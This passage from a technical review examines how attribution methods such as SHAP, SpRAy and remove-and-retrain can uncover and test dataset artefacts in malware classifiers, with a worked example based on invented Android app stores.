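*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on a text model's internal features after known edits to the text. SHAP identified the features affected by inserted sentiment with an AUC of 0.792. For deletions, the AUCs were 0.520 and 0.509 in two tests, barely better than guessing, although the model's output reflected the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. The suggested reason is that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. SHAP could miss the effect of an absent trace in malware data for the same reason if the absence alters many features at once.

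The closest test to one on a malware feature table is a user study. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a table of census data and a classifier that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and six used a model built from one-feature functions that they could plot. Kaur and colleagues had planted several flaws in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38.

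Only four of the 11 identified this flaw, even though one question was about the relationship between age and income. Three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that several job categories were duplicates. The study shows that people can overlook a flaw while looking at a plot of the relevant feature. It does not show whether SHAP helped, because the counts combine both tools and no group worked without one. Participants also tended to favour deploying the classifier despite noticing suspicious details, in some cases even when Kaur and colleagues showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced participants did this less often.

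None of these experiments used malware features. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first try their explanation method on a model guaranteed to use a known artefact. For malware, developers could shuffle the labels, add an invented import to every file now labelled malicious, train a classifier and check whether SHAP ranks that import first. Success would show that the method can find a single strong feature, but not that it can find a weak trace spread over many features.

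### Why malware data make discovery harder

The number of features is itself an obstacle. EMBER2024 has 2,568 features, so a chart of the top 20 shows less than 1% of them. Mohammed and Zhang had 56,526. Before training, they removed a few, including two named malicious_vt and benign_vt, which were apparently based on VirusTotal's verdicts. Those names were enough to raise suspicion, but others, such as the string "QQSV", meant nothing until experts examined the original files.

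Some features have no usable name. Anderson and Roth hashed the name of each function that a program imports to one of 1,024 positions in EMBER's feature vector. If a collection contains 50,000 different function names, about 49 share each position. A large attribution to position 417 could come from any of the names assigned to it. The vector alone does not show which names those are or how common each is among malicious and benign files, but an analyst can find out from the original import lists.

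An artefact can be missing from a chart of the top 20 features if its effect is spread over many features. Suppose that traces of a file's age add 2.0 to its log-odds of being malware, with 0.05 coming from each of 40 features. If 20 other features have attributions of 0.10 each, they fill the chart, although the file's age has as much influence as all of them together. Conditional SHAP can make this worse by dividing one feature's credit among its copies, as Mohseni and colleagues prove.

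Finally, some artefacts look like evidence of malice. An analyst would probably question a store address near the top of a list, but not getDeviceId, because spyware is a plausible explanation for it. Yet the importance of getDeviceId in Android classifiers also depends partly on the age of the apps. When a chart matches an analyst's expectations, it gives them no reason to check how the files were collected.

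### Clustering explanations

Instead of reading explanations one at a time, an analyst can look for groups of files that the classifier treats in similar ways. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed a procedure for this called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It has four main steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.
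2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to decide which classes to inspect. A large jump between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups.

They applied SpRAy to an image classifier that recognised horses, and SpRAy produced four groups. One contained horses and riders, another contained hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two contained images with a photographer's source tag, in portrait and landscape format. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers pasted one onto a picture of a car, the classifier changed its answer to "horse". Because of this test, Clark and colleagues' results do not overturn the finding, although they weaken the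 heatmaps as evidence for it.

The researchers had already seen the source tag in individual heatmaps, but a second artefact, in a different network, was new to them. The eigenvalues for aeroplane pictures suggested several distinct groups. In one group, the network recognised the images partly by the padding added at the borders to make them square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

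*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automated the last step by scoring how well the groups in each class separate, so that analysts can start with the most suspicious classes. The evidence that attributions can reveal unsuspected artefacts is still limited to a few successful cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not plant hidden artefacts to measure how many SpRAy would miss.

The same steps could work with SHAP values for malware. An analyst might add up the attributions within feature groups, cluster the files of each class separately, and check whether any cluster comes mainly from one market, year or compiler. But malware families would form clusters too, many of them unrelated to how the samples were collected.

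An artefact shared by almost a whole class would also look different from the source tag. In the invented collection, the linear classifier's attribution for the store address is slightly negative in the 9,900 benign apps that contain it and strongly positive in the other 100. The unusual cluster is therefore the 100 apps without the artefact. An analyst who asks why the classifier treats them differently could find the address, but one who assumes that small clusters contain the artefact would look for something present in those 100 apps.

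### Comparing sources

Researchers often know where their files came from, even if they do not know which features reveal the source, so they can compare explanations between sources. Liu and colleagues compared explanations between years and found seven date-dependent Android features that Google's documentation did not identify.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies a systematic version to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are texts written to make a language model misbehave. The researchers train a linear classifier on several datasets together, then retrain it with each dataset left out in turn. For feature j, they calculate

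r_j = the minimum over all datasets i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the feature's weight with all the datasets and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i. An r_j near 1 means the weight remains stable. If a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, r_j is 0.125, and the feature may be a shortcut specific to that dataset. Some of these shortcuts occur in both malicious and benign texts throughout the collection, but predict the label only because of how the datasets were combined.

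This method uses weights, not SHAP values, and may not suit a malware collection. If all the malware comes from one archive, excluding that archive leaves no malware to train on. When several features carry the same information, retraining can also shift weight between them for reasons unrelated to the excluded source.

An analyst can also keep the classifier fixed and compare its attributions on files from different sources. In the invented collection, the store address has an average attribution of −0.085 for benign apps from the official store. If the analyst then obtains benign apps from another market, where only 5% contain the address, the average rises to +0.855 with the same classifier and background data. Ranking features by this difference would put the address near the top even if nobody had suspected it. Apps from two markets can also differ in what they do, so a large difference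 is only a reason to look more closely.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) provides some evidence for comparing attributions with a reference group, although it studies classifiers that use both images and text and does not use SHAP. Its method measures how much the image, the text and their interaction contribute to each prediction, then flags predictions with unusual proportions. It flagged every case with a planted image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a planted text shortcut, with no false alarms, but the test groups had at most 15 examples each. The method could miss an artefact that most files in the reference group contain, because relying on that artefact would be the classifier's usual behaviour.

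*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares three models: the model under test, one trained on balanced data, and one that predicts a suspected source of bias, such as a patient characteristic. The method divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by attribution for each model, and compares the rankings. For malware, the third model could predict an app's market or year. Features that matter to both that model and the malware classifier, but not to the balanced one, would be candidates for artefacts. The analyst would need to know which property of the files to predict, but would not need to suspect any particular feature. An artefact from an unrecorded source, such as a fault in the logging software, could still go unnoticed.

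## How can a suspicion raised by an attribution be tested?

An attribution can make an analyst suspect an artefact, but confirming the suspicion requires changing the files, the training data or the classifier. Researchers use five main tests, which give different kinds of evidence.

| Test | What a clear effect shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the feature in valid files | This classifier relies on the feature | Editing a file usually changes other features too |
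| Remove the feature from the test files | This classifier's performance depends on the feature | The altered files may resemble nothing in the training data |
| Remove the feature everywhere and retrain | The remaining features cannot fully replace it | The retrained classifier is not the one under suspicion |
| Collect files in which the feature no longer goes with the label | This classifier fails on such files | The new files may differ in other ways |
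| Train a very simple model | Simple patterns are enough to predict the labels | The suspected classifier may use other patterns |

### Changing the feature in valid files

The most direct test of reliance is to edit one property of a working file and compare the classifier's scores before and after. For example, an analyst could add the store address to a spyware app as an unused string. If the classifier now labels the app benign, the address caused an error. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a paper on reducing reliance on shortcuts, calls such label-preserving edits interventions.

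Changing a number in the feature table is easier and isolates one feature, but it can create a combination of values that no file could have. Editing the file itself avoids this but changes several features at once. For example, adding a string to an Android app changes its size, and the analyst must sign the app again. The analyst can control for these side effects by rebuilding a second copy with a meaningless string of the same length.

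*Delphi Scanner* (2026) describes a test of its Windows malware detector on 106 malicious files packed with UPX and unpacked versions of the same files. Each pair contains the same malware, so differences between families cannot affect the comparison. But unpacking also exposes the program's code and imports, so a change in the malware score could come from those rather than from removing traces of the packer. Packing harmless programs would better test whether packing itself raises the score.

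### Removing a feature, with and without retraining

Arp and colleagues compared both kinds of removal on classifiers that identify the author of source code. Their data were 1,632 C++ files from a 2017 programming competition, written by 204 programmers who had all solved the same eight problems. They compared each programmer's files and found that most programmers had copied a personal template from one solution to the next, often including code that the solution never used. The researchers wrote a tool to delete this unused code and applied it to two published methods.

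When they deleted the unused code from the test files only, the accuracy of both methods fell by 48%, so the original classifiers depended heavily on that code. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained, accuracy fell by only 6% for one method and 7% for the other, so the remaining code identifies authors almost as well. An analyst who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the unused code hardly mattered to the original classifiers.

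Arp and colleagues found it encouraging that the retrained classifiers appeared to use more reliable features. However, the tool deleted only unused code, so the retrained classifiers could still recognise any copied template code that a solution used.

The drop of 48% may also exaggerate how much the classifier originally relied on the templates, since files without them look unlike the training files. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that when researchers remove features only at test time, a model's random starting weights can influence the result. The paper proposes a change to training to reduce the problem.

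The size of the drop in accuracy also depends on how the analyst removes the feature. On the invented collection of 11,000 apps, the rule that flags every app without the store's address has an accuracy of 0.986. If the analyst records the address as absent from every app, the rule flags them all and its accuracy falls to 0.091. If the analyst records it as present in every app, the rule flags none and its accuracy falls to 0.909. Shuffling the values among the apps lowers accuracy to about 0.83. All three drops show that the rule relies on the address, but their sizes mean little by themselves.

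### The remove-and-retrain benchmark

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned retraining into a way to compare attribution methods. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
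3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in the attribution method's favour.

They justify retraining with a comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar, not from lost information. Under ROAR, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

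Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the result is ambiguous if accuracy does not drop. The removed inputs may have been useless to the original model, or other inputs may carry the same information. They remove inputs in stages and look for a sudden drop, because accuracy may not fall until the last of several fully redundant features is gone. They also warn that if an algorithm selects features, researchers should mask the ones it ignored before retraining. This applies to boosted trees. If the original trees used the linker version and ignored an equally informative Rich header, new trees could switch to the header.

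Later papers identified further problems. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and the retrained network can read the answer from the position of the blank area. In terms of mutual information, with class C, removal pattern M and altered input x′,

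I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the pattern, and the third offsets the second to the extent that the pattern is hard to recover from the altered input. If an analyst deletes the same columns for every file, the pattern M is constant and the last two terms are zero. But blanking each file's own top ten features can leak the label through the pattern. Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, fills in removed pixels so that the pattern is harder to recover. It needs no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%.

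In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps without using the image or the network. The blurring therefore could not add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Removing pixels according to a blurred map tends to remove solid blocks, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels.

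Malware feature tables usually have no neighbouring pixels to blur, but Song and colleagues also give a counterexample that applies to any data. In it, the label depends only on the first of two features, and the attribution marks whichever feature is important to a given model. A fake explanation that always marks the first feature gets a better ROAR score than this attribution, although it contains no information about the model.

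Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, which leaves in those with large negative attributions. A retrained network can use these to identify the class. Ranking by absolute value solves that problem but not the problem of redundant features. They prefer to keep the top-ranked features and briefly retrain the existing network, or only its last layer, so that the result depends more on the original model. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels, but with full retraining, and found that this barely separated good attribution methods from bad ones.

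These criticisms all limit what an analyst can learn about an artefact by retraining. Accuracy after retraining measures how well the remaining data predict the label, regardless of which features the original classifier used.

### Why deleting one feature is seldom enough

In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) retrained classifiers on different groups of features from 3.6 million network traffic records. In six of the seven attack categories, one machine sent 99.5% of the attack traffic, so its address was an obvious shortcut. The figures below are F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the two classes, on recording sessions left out of the training data.

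| Features | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic behaviour, protocol details, ports and machine addresses | 88.36 | 89.86 |
| The same without machine addresses | 88.07 | 89.33 |
| Traffic behaviour only | 92.58 | 90.62 |
| Traffic behaviour and timestamps | 99.28 | 90.62 |

Deleting the addresses changed almost nothing. Either the classifiers had not relied on them or other features took their place, and retraining alone cannot show which. Roy and Minu attribute the improvement in the third row to the removal of ports and protocol details, which they believe also reflected the test network. Their explanation is plausible, but the gain of about 4 points is weak evidence for it because the scores varied by 6 to 8 points between random splits.

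The last row shows a shortcut that testing on new sessions did not expose. Each type of attack had its own recording period, so timestamps still predicted the label in sessions the classifier had never seen. Testing a suspected shortcut therefore requires data in which the suspected feature no longer predicts the label.

*Peel, Don't Whack* describes a related "Whac-a-Mole" effect from earlier research, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. Mohammed and Zhang studied Windows classifiers that showed a similar effect, with their reliance shifting from compiler traces to certificate fragments. *Peel, Don't Whack* also explains that training data alone cannot generally settle which features are shortcuts, because two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

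### Comparing with a very simple model

If a very simple model does as well as a complex one, the dataset may be too easy to show that the complex model has learned anything sophisticated. Arp and colleagues tested this on VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in short pieces of source code. The dataset contained 39,757 pieces, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. Programs reserve memory for data in buffers, and some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. For instance, a size of 32 characters occurred 116 times, 115 of them in safe code.

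They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the ten most important tokens in each piece. The token INT1, which stands for a number and often for a buffer size, was among them in 70.8% of cases. Brackets and commas also ranked highly, although they are common in both classes. Arp and colleagues concluded that the network relied on combinations of artefacts.

For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine on sequences of three tokens. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable pieces, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker, and it had about one eighteenth as many parameters. Short token sequences are therefore enough to do well on this dataset, but this does not prove that VulDeePecker uses the same sequences or that they are artefacts.

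Data preparation also weakens the link to buffer sizes, because VulDeePecker replaces numbers with tokens such as INT0 and INT1 before the network receives the code. Arp and colleagues themselves note that the network then cannot tell how large a buffer is. It therefore could not have learned directly that buffers of 32 characters are usually safe. A more direct test would be to change the suspicious tokens in valid code and run the network again.

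The intrusion detector Kitsune is a similar case. It computes 115 features for each network packet and passes them to 12 small neural networks, and a final network combines their results. Arp and colleagues examined a 119-minute recording in which the Mirai malware infects a network of three computers and nine smart devices. They noticed that packet frequency changed sharply when the attack began and that all harmless traffic seemed to stop.

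Their simple detector counted packets in ten-second windows. It raised an alarm if the count was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile of counts in clean traffic. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.6% of malicious packets, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune. Results on this recording therefore cannot justify Kitsune's complexity. Arp and colleagues do not claim that packet counts would detect Mirai in practice, or that Kitsune could not detect other attacks.

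A simple model can also miss a shortcut. In Roy and Minu's experiment, timestamps greatly improved the boosted trees but did not improve the linear model. The attacks occurred in several separate periods, and a tree can isolate each period, which is impossible with the linear model's single straight boundary.

### Breaking the link with new data

The market swap by Chow and colleagues and the date swap by Liu and colleagues are the strongest tests of this kind on Android, because reversing the suspected link made classifiers perform worse than indiscriminate guessing. A smaller drop in performance on new data is harder to interpret.

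To limit other explanations, an analyst should match the new files to the old ones by publication date, antivirus threshold and share of malware. A change in malware families could also contribute to a loss. Chow and colleagues measure "family overlap", the percentage of malware in the test set that belongs to families in the training set. In the Transcendent dataset, new families steadily replaced old ones between 2015 and 2018, while APIGraph had no clear trend over the same years. If family overlap falls when the market changes, the analyst cannot attribute the whole loss to the market.

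### Correcting a malware classifier

Few malware studies use an attribution to correct a classifier and then test the corrected classifier on data from another source or period. Perasso and colleagues only measure how much attribution falls on unused bytes. Mohammed and Zhang recommend datasets that control for packing, compilers and metadata, and features from running programs, but leave this to future work. Gwak and colleagues recorded their event logs again and retrained their classifier, but the scores they reported were for the new recordings.

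The closest work on Android is *TIF* (2025), which trains detectors to favour features that remain useful over time and tests them on ten successive intervals. It addresses the general decline in detectors' performance as malware changes and does not start from a suspicious attribution. It could also leave a market artefact in place, because a store address that separates the classes in every period would appear to be a stable feature.

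Another option is to vary the training data. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) reports that perturbing or removing shortcut features cut one network detector's F1 score from 94.89% to below 50%, and proposes generating more varied traffic. A developer could add the store address to randomly chosen apps in both classes. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, a classifier unaffected by a complete set of such edits depends only on the features that matter. But changing only the address would leave every other trace of the store in place.

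### A worked procedure

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 benign apps from an official store and 1,000 malicious apps from a third-party market. A linear classifier uses three features, which are independent of one another within each class.

| Feature | Weight | Benign apps with it | Malicious apps with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of the official store | −2 | 99% | 5% |
| Call to the store's licensing service | −1 | 97% | 6% |
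| Code that sends text messages in the background | +1 | 2% | 60% |

An app's score is 1.5 plus the weights of the features it contains, and the classifier flags every app with a positive score. It catches 97.8% of the malicious apps and flags 1.1% of the benign ones, for an accuracy of 0.988.

The analyst first writes down the suspicion that the classifier recognises the official store by its address and will therefore flag harmless apps from elsewhere. Mohseni and colleagues recommend stating the data distribution, so the analyst also records the choice of interventional SHAP, the model output it divides among the features, and the background data. Evidence that malware authors remove the address for a reason related to the attack would count against calling the address spurious.

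The next step is to compute attributions for the malicious apps under two backgrounds. The second background consists of benign apps from the third-party market. Of these apps, 5% contain the address, 6% contain the licensing call and 2% contain the messaging code.

| Feature | Whole collection as background | Benign third-party apps as background |
|---|---|---|
| Store address | +1.71 | 0 |
| Licensing call | +0.83 | 0 |
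| Messaging code | +0.53 | +0.58 |

Comparing the malware with harmless apps from the same market removes most of the differences that separate it from the whole collection. Attributions near zero for the address in the first column would weaken the suspicion, especially if they stayed near zero after the analyst shuffled each column to expose cancellation. A much larger attribution for the messaging code in the second column would suggest that the classifier could detect malware without relying on the market.

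The address and the licensing call both reveal the store, so the analyst groups them. Their attributions add up to 2.54 of the total 3.06, or 83%. Adding them is safe here because the classifier is linear. A small group total would be evidence against the suspicion even if the address alone had a noticeable attribution, because the licensing call would be offsetting it.

As a positive control, the analyst adds a meaningless string to 95% of the malicious training apps and 1% of the benign ones, then trains a separate copy of the classifier. The copy may not learn the string, so the analyst must check by adding it to test apps and removing it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), models trained on four pairs of sounds benefited from a misleading background sound, but training on a fifth pair, dogs and clocks, produced no sign of the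 shortcut. If the copy relies on the string and SHAP ranks it highly, a low attribution for the market group in the original classifier would be credible evidence against the suspicion. It would mean little if SHAP missed the string.

The analyst then adds the store address to every malicious app that lacks it, keeping the files valid, to break the link between the address and the label. The share of malicious apps that the classifier catches falls from 97.8% to 56.4%, and to zero when the licensing call is added as well. If detection fell as much for copies rebuilt with a meaningless string, the cause would be the rebuilding and not the address.

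A stronger test uses new apps from both markets, matched by date, antivirus threshold and malware families. Suppose the market traces are as common in each market as before, and the messaging code is as common in each class.

| Market | Benign apps flagged | Malicious apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Official store | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Third-party market | 95.1% | 97.8% |

The classifier's verdict depends almost entirely on which market an app comes from. If the classifier had instead flagged most malicious apps and few benign ones in both markets, the analyst would have to drop the prediction that it fails elsewhere, even if the edits had shown that it relies on the address.

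When the analyst deletes the address and retrains on the original collection, the artefact remains almost intact. The best classifier using the two remaining features flags every app without the licensing call. Its accuracy on similar data is still 0.967, but it flags 94% of the benign third-party apps.

Finally, the analyst retrains on apps from both markets, with the same share of malware in each, so that neither trace of the store predicts the label. The new classifier flags apps that contain the messaging code. It catches only 60% of the malware but flags 2% of the benign apps in each market. If it had still flagged most benign third-party apps, the market imbalance could not have been the main cause of the false alarms.

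The analyst then tests the new classifier on later apps from a third market not used in the earlier steps. If the rates stay near 60% and 2%, the analyst can report the artefact and replace the original classifier. If false alarms rise sharply, the analyst should look for another difference between the sources before using either classifier.
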